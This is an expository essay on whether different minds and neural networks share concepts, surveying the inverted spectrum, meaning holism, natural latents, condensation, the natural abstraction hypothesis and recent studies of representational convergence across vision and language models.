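John Locke suggested in 1690 that a violet might produce in one person's mind the same idea that a marigold produces in another's, and that neither would ever find out. In this scenario, known as the inverted spectrum, both people call violets "violet" and sort flowers the same way, so comparing their words would not reveal the difference.

Comparing how colors relate to each other might reveal whether one person's color experiences are swapped relative to another's. If swapping two experiences would change which colors look similar, a person with swapped experiences would judge similarities differently. A swap could stay hidden only if it preserved all the similarities, as swapping *a* and *b* does in a set of three experiences where both are equally similar to *c*. Color experience does not seem to have this symmetry. For example, the most vivid yellow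 looks much lighter than the most vivid blue, so someone who saw blue wherever others saw yellow should find it odd that people call lemons a light color.

Kawakita and colleagues tested the idea with Gromov-Wasserstein matching. *Is my "red" your "red"?* used judgments of how similar 93 colors are to one another, from 426 people with typical color vision and 257 with atypical color vision. Without using color labels, the method correctly matched colors between two groups of people with typical vision, but it failed between people with typical and atypical vision. If the similarity structure for typical vision had had a hidden symmetry, the correct match and the inverted one would have fit equally well.

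*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita et al., 2023) extended the comparison to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and to RGB and LAB, two standard systems for describing colors with numbers. GPT-4's similarity judgments matched those of people with typical vision very well, and GPT-3.5's matched them less well. An ordinary correlation between two tables of similarities requires pairing one side's red with the other side's red in advance. Matching without labels is a stricter test because the pairing has to be worked out from the similarities themselves.

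This is good evidence against a swap that rearranges the colors of typical viewers as a group. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because the method compared whole groups and a rare person with swapped experiences would hardly have affected the result. It also does not rule out a person whose experiences all differ in kind from everyone else's but relate to one another in the same way. The result for GPT-4 illustrates this limit, since a system can reproduce the relations among colors whether or not it experiences color. Ruling out such a person would require an argument that an experience of red is nothing more than its place among the other colors, which matching cannot establish.

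### The dispute over holism

A related dispute is whether matched concepts are really shared. According to meaning holism, a concept gets its content from its relations to all the other concepts in the same mind. In their 1992 book *Holism*, Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore drew the uncomfortable consequence that two people who differ in any belief share no concepts. If Joan believes that mushrooms grow from spores and John believes that they grow from seeds, their concepts of a mushroom have different relations and therefore different contents. So do all their other concepts, since these are connected to "mushroom" too. Joan would also share no concepts with herself a year ago if any of her beliefs had changed since.

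A natural answer is that their concepts are similar, if not identical. Fodor replied with a dilemma, using the example of two people's concepts of George Washington. Suppose their concepts are similar because the two people share many beliefs about him. If those beliefs are identical, then some contents are identical, and similarity has not replaced identity. If the beliefs are only similar, the explanation assumes the similarity it was meant to explain.

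Goldstone and Rogosky's solution is ABSURDIST, an algorithm that matches Joan's concept "mushroom" with John's using only the distances between concepts within each person's system. It needs no belief or feature that both people share. They think such a match is all people need to talk to each other. A match also requires more than similarity. John's concept of an alligator may be quite similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two do not match, because his concept of a crocodile has a role even closer to hers.

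The algorithm assumes that a distance of 2 in Joan's system means the same as a distance of 2 in John's, so the two people must at least share the relation of similarity. One could object that this brings the dilemma back for distances, but the assumption seems modest. A psychologist can measure similarity from a person's behavior, for instance by how often they confuse two things, without first deciding whether anyone else has the same concepts.

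Paul Churchland had defended a version of the similarity answer based on neural networks. He identified a concept with a position in the space of a brain's or a network's possible patterns of activity. Fodor and Lepore objected that positions in two spaces are comparable only if the spaces have the same dimensions, and that no two brains' spaces do. Churchland answered in 1998 that the spaces need not have the same dimensions, because one can compare the shapes that the concepts form within each space. He cited experiments in which Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort colors. The networks received their inputs in different forms and had different numbers of internal units, yet the distances between patterns within one network correlated strongly with the corresponding distances within another.

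Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 in "All at Sea in Semantic Space". They argued in part that a theory of meaning has to explain what concepts refer to and what makes thoughts true, and that similarity of shape explains neither. In the small example, A's three distances could be between kinds of mushroom and B's between kinds of cheese, and *a* would still match *z* perfectly. Goldstone and Rogosky accept that their algorithm can match Joan's concept to John's but cannot show that either is about mushrooms.

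Churchland therefore has a good answer to the claim that different minds cannot be compared, but not to the question of what their concepts are about. Outside evidence could supply part of that answer. An anchor can be a thing, such as a particular rabbit that two agents have both seen, rather than a thought about it. This is a reply to Fodor, who could ask whether the agents have to share a concept before they can share an anchor. But having seen the same rabbit would still leave them with Quine's problem about rabbits and rabbit parts.

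## Conditions under which translation is guaranteed

When matching concepts by their relations, nobody can be sure beforehand that a match exists. Two recent mathematical theories give conditions under which an agent can be sure that another agent's concepts contain enough information to recover its own, without knowing what the other agent's concepts are. John Wentworth and David Lorell's theory of natural latents deals with one concept at a time, while Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with whole systems of concepts.

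### Mediation and redundancy

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. As Quine pointed out, agents can make identical predictions and still have very different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

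*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) illustrates the conditions with a small example. A fair coin decides whether a page is about animals or tools. Each word on an animal page is "cat" or "dog" with equal probability, and each word on a tool page is "hammer" or "saw" with equal probability. Let X₁ and X₂ be the first two words. Alice and Bob both expect "cat" first and "dog" second on one page in eight, and both expect never to see "cat" and "saw" on the same page.

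A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once its value λ is known:

P(*x*₁, *x*₂ | λ) = P(*x*₁ | λ) P(*x*₂ | λ).

A reader who sees "cat" learns a lot about the next word, unless they already know that the page's topic is animals, in which case they learn nothing more about it from seeing "cat".

A latent Λ′ is redundant if each part of the world is enough to work it out:

Λ′ = *f*₁(X₁) = *f*₂(X₂).

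The topic passes this test too, because it can be inferred from either word alone. A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent, but many latents satisfy only one. The topic together with the first word mediates, but it is not redundant because the first word can't be recovered from the second. A latent that always has the same value is redundant, since anyone can infer it, but it explains none of the dependence between the words.

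### A mediator determines anything redundant

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that if Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ. If two people throw dice in unconnected rooms and their results always agree, each die must always land the same way. Similarly, once the value of Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so *f*₁(X₁) and *f*₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are always equal, because both are Λ′, so neither can vary. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of Λ′.

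If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant. Bob's latent mediates, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that each agent's latent fully explains how the two parts are related. So Bob's latent determines Alice's. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other.

No other mediating latent gives Alice this assurance. Bob can use the first word, X₁, as his latent, since it trivially mediates: once we know X₁, X₂ adds no information about it. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's, it must then be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂ alone, which makes it redundant. If Alice's latent didn't have to mediate, useless latents would also qualify, including a constant.

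Translation is guaranteed in only one direction. If Bob's latent is the topic plus the first word, he can tell Alice the topic, but she can't reconstruct his latent from hers. The guarantee also doesn't require accurate models, because the independence has to hold only in each agent's own model. Two agents who make the same mistaken predictions can still translate each other's latents perfectly.

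### Coins and gases

Real latents satisfy the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits of entropy, or uncertainty, where the result of a fair coin flip has 1 bit and a known fact has 0. If Λ falls short of mediating by ε_med, and each part of the world leaves at most ε_red of uncertainty about Λ′, then the uncertainty about Λ′ for someone who knows Λ is at most

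ε_med + 2ε_red.

In one worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whether heads or tails came up more often. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant because Carol can compute it from that batch and usually guess it from the other.

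Her guess leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, almost all of it from coins that are close to fair. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so for around 6% of coins the second batch gives little information about which side came up more often in the first. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias can work out the median with at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty. So if Bob thinks about coins in terms of bias and Alice in terms of medians, his concept almost determines hers.

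With one flip per batch, the guarantee is nearly empty. The second flip matches the first with probability 2/3, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The bound is then 1.84 bits, more than the 1 bit of uncertainty in an unknown flip. A more careful calculation, using the fact that the first batch reveals its own median without error, halves the bound to 0.918 bits. No tighter bound could make the translation accurate, because even someone who knew the exact bias would have an average uncertainty of about 0.72 bits about a single flip.

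Temperature is a better example of a natural latent, though an approximate one. In a container of gas at equilibrium, we can estimate the temperature precisely from any chunk with enough molecules, so temperature is approximately redundant. Molecular motion is chaotic, so once we know the temperature, learning the detailed state of one chunk barely helps us predict the state of a distant one. An agent with a completely different theory of gases would still have to represent temperature somehow, if its theory made the same predictions and explained why distant chunks resemble each other.

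Quantities that survive a scrambling process are also natural latents. If someone shakes a sealed box of red and white marbles for long enough, all we can learn about the new arrangement from the old one is how many marbles are red. We can count the red marbles in either arrangement, so their number is a natural latent between the two.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that words tend to name natural latents. This would help Bob when Alice shows him two "apples" and 64 concepts include both. If only a few of those concepts are natural latents, two examples might be enough for him to tell which one she means.

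### Testing the assumptions

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample showing that similar predictions are not enough. Alice is almost certain that a communication line copies a million-bit message perfectly, while Bob is almost certain that the line is broken and puts out random noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. For Alice, the message is a natural latent between the line's input and its output. For Bob, the input and output have nothing in common, so the natural latent is empty. Both latents are natural to within about a billionth of a bit. Alice's latent carries a million bits more than Bob's, even though their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by a standard measure, since that much evidence would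 bring either around to the other's view.

People who disagree about whether a line works naturally think about it differently, but the example rules out any general theorem that a small distance between predictions, measured this way, means a small difference between natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell found a partial repair using one method of constructing natural latents. The two latents it yields still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the line. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a bound of this kind for all cases, but it gets worse as the number of observed variables grows.

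Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same parts. Suppose a page has two columns, each with its own topic, and each column has one word at the top and one at the bottom. If Alice divides the page into top and bottom, the pair of topics is an exact natural latent. If Bob divides it into left and right, the halves are independent, and an empty latent mediates between them perfectly. Bob then doesn't need a concept of topic, even though he and Alice assign the same probability to every possible page.

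The size of the parts matters too. A die's bias is far from redundant over 1,000 separate rolls, because no single roll reveals it. The bias is much closer to redundant when the parts are the first 500 rolls and the last 500.

The guarantee assumes that Bob's latent explains the whole relation between the parts. This assumption is easy to satisfy even when Bob lacks Alice's concept, which makes the guarantee disappointing. Suppose Bob has no concept of topic and predicts each word from a memorized table of word pairs. If we count the first word as his latent, the theorem applies, and Alice can compute the topic from it, but she does so by applying her own rule to the word.

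Finally, a translation can exist but be impossible to find in practice. For example, Bob might store a long natural latent in encrypted form. His version determines Alice's, since decrypting it gives hers back, but she might never be able to decrypt it without the key. If the latent distinguished only two topics, she could work out the translation by noting Bob's latent for a few pages they had both read. She could not do this for a latent with more possible values than she could ever observe. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to do the hard work of figuring out which words refer to which latents.

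### How natural a latent can be

Exact natural latents are rare. Suppose Alice sees a random bit and Bob sees a copy of it, except that one time in a hundred a fresh coin flip replaces the copy. Every combination of their bits is then possible, so a function of Alice's bit is certain to agree with a function of Bob's only if both functions are the same constant. Only a constant is therefore exactly redundant, although the two bits share 0.955 bits of information, according to *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026).

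That article connects natural latents to two older measures of what a pair of variables has in common. Gács and Körner's measure, from 1973, is the most information both agents can extract with certainty. Wyner's, from 1975, is the least information a latent must contain to explain the whole relation between the variables. An exact natural latent exists only when the two measures are equal. For a bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, Gács and Körner's measure is 0 and Wyner's is 0.873 bits, while the two bits share 0.531 bits of information.

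The gap limits approximate natural latents as well. For any latent and any two views of the world, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) derives the equation

*r*_A + *r*_B = *J* − *I* + *m*.

Here *r*_A is what Bob's view would still add to Alice's knowledge of the latent, and *r*_B is what her view would add to his. *J* is the information the latent carries about both views together, *I* is the information the views share, and *m* is the shared information the latent leaves unexplained. If the latent explains all the shared information for the 10% copy, *m* is 0 and *J* is at least 0.873, so *r*_A + *r*_B is at least 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits.

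For quantities that follow bell curves, a latent that explains all the agreement between two agents leaves each with a remainder that approaches half a bit as their views become more alike, and falls to zero only when the views are identical. The bias of a die behaves similarly. If Alice and Bob each have a long run of rolls, adding his run to hers doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit of information however many rolls she started with. Allowing some unexplained agreement reduces the remainder, but for nearly identical views the larger of the two errors is still at least about a fifth of a bit.

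Carol's median avoids the limit because it explains less. It shows which side came up more often but not how biased the coin is, so it doesn't mediate. Losing half a bit matters little for a concept that carries 20 bits, but it is a large part of the content of one that answers a single yes-or-no question. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is therefore most useful for concepts that carry a lot of information and that many observations pin down, such as temperature.

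### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that can be inferred from every part of the world, and a lot of structure does not fit this pattern. For example, 36 points on a plane might form four clusters of the same shape, arranged in two groups, with the clusters in each group near each other. A point's position gives a good deal of information about where its own cluster is, but almost none about the exact position of a cluster in the other group. No single latent can both explain all these relations and be inferred from each point.

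Eisenstat's theory, published in 2025, gives each latent a scope, which is the set of observations it is about. In the example, the scope of the shape is all 36 points, the scope of a group's location is the points in that group, and the scope of a cluster's location is the points in that cluster. Each point also has some leftover detail of its own. The latents whose scope includes an observation must together be enough to reconstruct it.

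The theory then judges a system of latents by how much someone would have to read to answer questions. A question about a set of observations S requires reading every latent whose scope overlaps S. The amount of reading is the conditioned score:

score(S) = Σ H(Y_A | all latents with scopes that strictly contain A),

where Y_A is the latent with scope A, H is entropy, and the sum runs over every A that overlaps S. The score is "conditioned" because whoever reads a narrow latent is already reading the broader ones above it, so only what the narrow one adds counts. The score can never be lower than the entropy of the observations in S. A system that reaches this minimum for every possible question is a perfect condensation.

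In an example with three words from Kirchner's page, the topic accounts for one bit and each word adds one more. The table gives the number of bits to read for each of three questions.

| Way of organizing the page | First word | First two words | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store each word separately | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Store everything in one latent | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Store the topic once, plus one bit per word | 2 | 3 | 4 |
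| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Storing everything together is ideal for compressing the page but wasteful for anyone who wants only the first word. Storing the words separately repeats the topic. Only the third arrangement is perfect. In the cluster example, the match is close but not perfect, because a single point gives only an estimate of where its cluster is.

Eisenstat's Theorem 5.15 applies when two agents each have a perfect condensation of the same observations. For any scope, one agent's latents for that scope and every scope containing it together determine the other agent's latents for the same scopes, and vice versa.

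The theorem has to compare collections of latents because individual latents need not match. Suppose Alice's extra bit for the first word separates "cat" and "hammer" from "dog" and "saw", while Bob's separates "cat" and "saw" from "dog" and "hammer". Both systems are perfect, but Alice's bit alone gives no information about Bob's, since his bit separates "cat" from "hammer" and hers groups them together. Once they know the topic, each can work out the other's bit.

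Theorem 6.8 covers imperfect systems, in which information may have leaked from one latent into its neighbors. It therefore uses a somewhat larger collection of the second agent's latents to limit our remaining uncertainty about the first agent's. The limit is loose if the second agent's latents depend on one another in ways that the broader latents don't explain.

Natural latents are a special case of condensation. Given a natural latent over several observations, we can build a condensation by assigning the latent to all of them and keeping each observation's own details separate, which roughly doubles the error. Eisenstat's theorem then implies that two agents' natural latents determine each other, as Wentworth and Lorell's theorem also does. Conversely, the latents in a condensation that concern more than one observation together form a weaker kind of natural latent, and recovering it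 may require all but one of the observations. It is an ordinary natural latent only when there is no finer structure, such as clusters within groups.

### Where condensation gives out

Some observations have no perfect condensation. For example, a staircase lamp has a switch at each end and is lit when exactly one switch is up. If people leave the switches up or down at random, any two of the three facts (the two switches and the lamp) are independent, but those two together determine the third. Storing all three separately takes 3 bits when 2 are enough. We could instead store only the two switches and count both as information about the lamp, but then answering a question about the lamp alone requires reading 2 bits, although the answer contains only 1. The three facts also have no non-trivial natural latent, because no single fact gives any information about another.

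The theory also describes a good system without giving a method for finding one, as Kirchner notes. Kirchner tried using the score to compare methods that extract features from GPT-2, a small language model. In one task, the shared concept was which of 50 words came first. One method found features such as "the first word is *gym*", and another found coarser divisions of the 50 words. The second scored better because a yes-or-no feature that applies to one of the 50 words carries 0.14 bits, while one that applies to ten of them carries 0.72. Kirchner did not test whether two systems with good scores end up with the same concepts, which is what Eisenstat's theorems are about.

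In 2026, Eisenstat gave an example in which two good systems match, but not one to one. A walker takes 1,000 steps, each up or down at random. Where the walker goes after step 500 depends on their position at that step but not on how they got there, so this position separates the two halves of the walk. Alice takes it as her broadest latent, then divides the halves using the positions at steps 250 and 750, and so on. Bob does the same with different cuts, starting at step 400.

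None of Bob's broad latents corresponds to Alice's latent for the walker's position at step 500. The position at step 400 gives only a rough estimate, typically off by about ten. Suppose, however, that Bob's finer latents include the positions at steps 498 and 502. If these are 10 and 14, the walker must have been at 12 at step 500. If both are 10, the walker was at 10 with probability 2/3 and otherwise at 8 or 12. A few of Bob's latents together therefore nearly determine one of Alice's, and vice versa, so the two can understand each other even though their latents can't be matched one to one.

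Eisenstat expects similar trouble in visual scenes, where a tree and its branches may not differ enough in scale for the theory to separate them cleanly. Finding conditions that cover such cases and still imply a useful match remains an open problem.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Neither theory implies that agents will form the concepts it describes. That further claim is Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the world contains compact summaries, useful for prediction, that a wide variety of minds will come to use.

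Wentworth and Lorell offer two intuitions, rather than theorems, for why systems would tend to track natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it. A system with limited capacity that has to predict one part of the world from another should therefore tend to keep the natural latent and drop the rest. A natural latent is also the largest redundant latent, so a system that can't rely on any single observation has a reason to track it.

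Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that agents share concepts almost entirely because the agents are alike. An agent with a black-and-white camera will not form a concept of blue. An agent with unlimited memory can use a giant table of what to do in every situation and needs no summaries. Harwood also describes a game in which an agent moves around a six-by-six grid of pixels and flips them between black and white. One agent earns points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, and another for a white rim around a black square. Harwood expects the first to develop concepts of top and bottom, and the second concepts of rim and middle, though they see the same grid through the same sensors. If the hypothesis has to exclude all such cases, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical agents have identical concepts.

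The game is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because its pixels start in a random arrangement. If their colors are independent, no part of the grid carries information about any other, so the agents have no natural latent to find. Their concepts come entirely from their goals. The game therefore shows that agents can need concepts that no theorem about shared information will supply, but it doesn't show that agents overlook natural latents where they exist.

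Wentworth's reply to Harwood narrows the hypothesis without making it trivial. Agents need to live in mostly the same environment. Differences in their senses matter less as they become more capable; for example, people learned to use radio waves and infrared light, which they can't see. Agents' goals and training pressures can differ, provided that these reward fairly general abilities and the agents acquire those abilities. Less capable agents may use only some of the natural concepts, but these should come from a definite list and not shade into one another. Wentworth says that one of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis would be to find that capable agents with different goals or training pressures don't converge.

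## Whether trained neural networks arrive at the same concepts

Wentworth's test of the natural abstraction hypothesis is hard to run on people because their brains and senses are much alike. Artificial neural networks differ more, since some have processed only pictures and others only text, and researchers can read every number in their representation spaces. Since 2024, researchers have argued about whether, and in what respects, these spaces become alike as networks improve.

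### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, pictures and sentences are the shadows, and the networks supposedly recover the reality behind them.

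The team compared networks by their neighbors. They took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, 1,024 pairs in all. For each picture, one can list the ten pictures closest to it in a vision model's space, and then the ten captions closest to its caption in a language model's space. The score is the share of the ten that both lists have in common, averaged over all *n* pictures:

(1/*n*) Σ |N_A(*i*) ∩ N_B(*i*)| / 10,

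where N_A(*i*) and N_B(*i*) are the two lists for picture *i*. Unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 1%.

Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of vision models, and the similarity also increased with the quality of the vision model. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve many tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones differed from each other and from the strong ones. More detailed captions also increased the similarity between the representations of text and pictures.

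However, the highest score between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16, which means the two lists shared fewer than two of their ten items. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or real disagreement. The score may understate how well the networks agree about broad concepts, because the ten pictures nearest to a robin could all be birds in both networks even if the two lists had no pictures in common.

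Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Few representations are good for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favors simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world made up of separate events. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs picked at random. If it learns this perfectly, the similarity between its vectors for *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

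log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))].

If *a* and *b* each have a probability of 10%, they would occur together 1% of the time by chance. If they actually occur together 4% of the time, the ratio is 0.04/0.01 = 4. A photographer and a writer who both record every event will find the same ratio, so a network trained on the photographs and one trained on the writing would end up with the same similarities.

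The argument assumes that neither record leaves anything out. Real records do, since a photograph can hardly express a belief in free speech and a sentence can't fully describe a solar eclipse. Huh and colleagues expect the amount of information two records share to limit how closely networks trained on them can agree. They also mention that some of the convergence may arise simply because researchers often try to build systems that resemble people.

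### Separating agreement from chance

Part of the evidence for convergence was an effect of network size. Besides the neighbor score, researchers often use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities in one network with all those in the other and gives a score from 0 to 1. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA and related measures tend to be higher for larger networks, even if the networks have nothing in common.

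One reason is width, the number of coordinates *d* in each vector. With many coordinates and few inputs, some of one network's coordinates line up with some of the other's by chance. For two networks that produce only independent random numbers, CKA on *n* inputs is about *d*/(*n* + *d*). With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.20 for 256 coordinates and 0.89 for 8,192, the width of the largest models in the comparison. Real embeddings are less evenly spread than random numbers, so the effect on them is usually smaller.

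Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers don't know in advance which layer of a vision model corresponds to which layer of a language model, so they compare every pair of layers and report the best result. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs that could match by chance, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions among the pictures and repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. Any agreement that remains is due to chance. After many shuffles, they set a zero point *z* that chance alone exceeds at most 5% of the time. A raw score *s* above *z* then becomes

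(*s* − *z*) / (1 − *z*),

and anything lower becomes 0. For example, a raw score of 0.50 with a zero point of 0.40 becomes 0.17, and so does a raw score of 0.90 with a zero point of 0.88.

The team applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA scores no longer rose systematically with model size. The neighbor score's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. Its chance level for any two layers is about 1% however wide the networks are, so there was little to correct. Agreement also vanished when the team compared the distances between nearby items rather than only which items were near. They therefore proposed a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which things are neighbors but not on the distances between them.

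The neighbor score also has the weakness that it depends on how many items one compares. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cite *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) for this problem in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*. As the collection grows, chance agreement falls, and the networks have to agree about finer differences. In a collection of a million pictures, for example, a robin's ten nearest neighbors may all be robins. A score of 0.16 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the collection. Doshi and colleagues prefer a measure based on how highly one network's nearest neighbors rank in the other's full ordering.

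### Which things are near, and how near

Gröger's comparison varied two things at once, because the neighbor score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two with a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it finds the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items, and the score is the share of links that two networks have in common. This score also tended to rise with the models' capability, and it stayed above chance for all 204 pairs. The paper concludes that convergence extends beyond local neighborhoods.

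This evidence is not fully independent of the neighbor score, because the shortest set of links always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. Such links make up at least 512 of the 1,023 in the set, so the rank correlation of 0.97 between the two scores is unsurprising.

The team's results on distances are more informative. They gave each neighbor or link that two networks shared a weight that depended on how well the networks agreed about its length:

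*w* = e^(−|log(*d*_A/*d*_B)| / *t*).

Here *d*_A and *d*_B are the two lengths, rescaled to make them comparable, and *t* is the tolerance. Two lengths that differ by 10% get a weight of 0.91 if *t* is 1, 0.39 if *t* is 0.1, and almost 0 if *t* is 0.01. With these three tolerances, the neighbor score kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its value. A stricter test always lowers the score, but it also shrank the advantage of more capable models. These models match each other better in which items are near which, but this improvement does not carry over well to exact distances. The same pattern appeared when the team compared models of video and text.

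Methods that match concepts using the sizes of the distances between them, such as Gromov-Wasserstein matching, are therefore less well justified between pictures and text than methods that use only the order of those distances.

### Translating without paired examples

A stricter test of whether two networks have similar concepts is whether one can translate between them without being given any matches. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for models that turn short texts into vectors. Their system, vec2vec, trained on a million vectors from each of two models. The vectors came from different texts, and the system never saw the texts themselves. It translates a vector from model 1 to model 2 in three steps:

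1. An input adapter A₁, a small network that serves only model 1, moves the vector into a shared space.
2. A network T, which serves both models, processes it there.
3. An output adapter B₂ turns the result into a vector for model 2.

The translation of a vector *x* is therefore B₂(T(A₁(*x*))).

Since there are no correct translations to learn from, the training uses indirect signs of a good one. An adversarial loss uses a second network, which is trained to distinguish translated vectors from model 2's real ones. As the system gets better at producing translations that this network mistakes for real vectors, its translations as a group come to resemble them. Similar networks operate in the shared space. Adversarial losses alone would not stop the system from sending texts about cats to where texts about dogs belong, and vice versa.

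A reconstruction loss penalizes changes to a vector that is mapped into the shared space and back to its own model. A cycle loss does the same for a vector translated to the other model and back. The cycle loss prevents the system from merging cats with dogs, but the system could still swap them in one direction and swap them again on the way back. A final loss penalizes translations if the similarities between them do not fit the target space. If dogs are closer to wolves than cats are, this loss helps to expose the swap. For one pair of models, the system matched 91% of texts correctly. Removing any one of the cycle loss, the similarity loss or the adversarial training in the shared space reduced this to zero.

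A translation counted as correct if the nearest of model 2's vectors was the one for the same text. Three of the models, GTE, E5 and Stella, build on the same earlier model, BERT, and at least 99% of their vectors matched without any translation, so correct translations between them are unimpressive. The table leaves out such pairs. For the remaining pairs, untranslated vectors almost never matched on the ordinary texts.

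| Texts | Number to choose from | Correct matches, by pair of models |
|---|---|---|
| Search questions and encyclopedia answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Questions and answers, with one model (CLIP) trained partly on images | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The 1% result was for translations between the models GTR and E5, in both directions. The correct record still ranked about 1,000th to 1,400th on average, compared with about 4,100th for guessing, so the translations preserved some information. Average cosine similarity to the correct vectors does not reveal this failure. For translations from GTR to E5, it was 0.82 for medical records and 0.83 for ordinary texts, but a rival method that matched almost nothing correctly also reached 0.83 in E5's space.

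The successes on ordinary texts are strong evidence that different text models have similar relations among their vectors, because those relations were the only information the system could use to translate between them. The medical results show that a translation learned on one subject can fail on another, but not whether it fails because the models represent medical concepts differently or because the translator had too little medical text to learn from.

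Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, found that a much simpler method translates between models as well as vec2vec or better. It groups each model's vectors into clusters and matches clusters across models by how similar each is to the others in its own model. It then uses the matched clusters as anchors to pair individual vectors roughly, fits a rotation to these pairs, and refines it repeatedly. The final map is linear and close to a rotation. The method used 60,000 vectors instead of two million, and it avoided the unstable training that had led Jha and colleagues to run vec2vec several times and keep the best result.

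Two spaces that differ by little more than a rotation must have similar distances between their vectors, which seems to contradict the findings about distance. But Dar compared text models with each other, whereas Gröger and You compared text models with picture or video models. Picking the right text from a list also requires only that its vector be the nearest, not that the distances match exactly.

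### Shared grammar

A theory of convergence should explain why networks agree and when to expect them to differ. Two proposals from October 2026 address both questions, starting from different assumptions about what the training data have in common.

Doshi and colleagues assume that a sentence has a hidden hierarchy, with abstract content at the top and words at the bottom, and that translations share only the upper levels. They invented pairs of languages with this structure. Each sentence starts as a single symbol at the top. In each of four rounds, rules replace every symbol with two new ones, which produces a sentence of 16 words. Both languages in a pair use the same rules in the early rounds and different rules in the later ones.

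The best way to predict the next word in these invented languages is to work upward from the words seen so far to the hidden symbols, then back down to the next word. If a network does this layer by layer, the representations of a sentence and its translation should be most alike in the middle layers. Real multilingual models show this pattern, and so did networks trained on the invented languages, even when each network had learned only one language.

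The theory also made a new prediction, that a layer's representations should be more alike across languages after subtracting everything that the previous layer linearly predicts. If each layer adds more abstract information to what it receives, the subtraction should leave mostly that new information. The prediction held for most layers of two language models, Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, for English paired with Romanian and with Polish.

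Doshi and colleagues distinguish similar geometry from shared coordinates. A network can arrange French sentences in the same pattern as English ones but along different directions, like the two networks whose spaces differed by a quarter turn. A detector that finds a topic in the English vectors would then fail on the French ones. In the experiments, more training data alone made the geometry of the two languages more similar, but a detector trained on one language worked on the other only when the networks' training data also included sentences that mixed the two. With a tenth as much mixing, the networks needed about ten times as much data for the detector to work on both languages.

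The theory assumes, but does not establish, that different languages, or pictures and their captions, share upper levels. If they do, it explains how networks could come to agree. The invented grammars also give every sentence a tree of the same shape, whereas the trees of sentences in real languages vary in shape.

### A theorem about matching pairs

Balestriero and LeCun (2026) study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. A JEPA is trained on pairs of inputs treated as two views of the same thing, such as two photographs of one street. It learns to give both inputs in a pair similar vectors, while a second part of the training objective keeps it from giving every input the same vector.

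The proof is short. Suppose that one JEPA trains on pictures and another on captions. Replace each picture and each caption with the state of the world that it shows. If the pairs of pictures and the pairs of captions connect the same states equally often, the two training problems become the same problem, and so they have the same solutions. If the solution is unique apart from rotation, the two networks must agree apart from rotation. The assumptions do most of the work:

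- The world has finitely many states, and every picture or caption identifies its state completely.
- The training pairs connect the same states in both media, with the same frequencies.
- Training finds the best solution for the whole population of data.
- That solution is unique apart from rotation.

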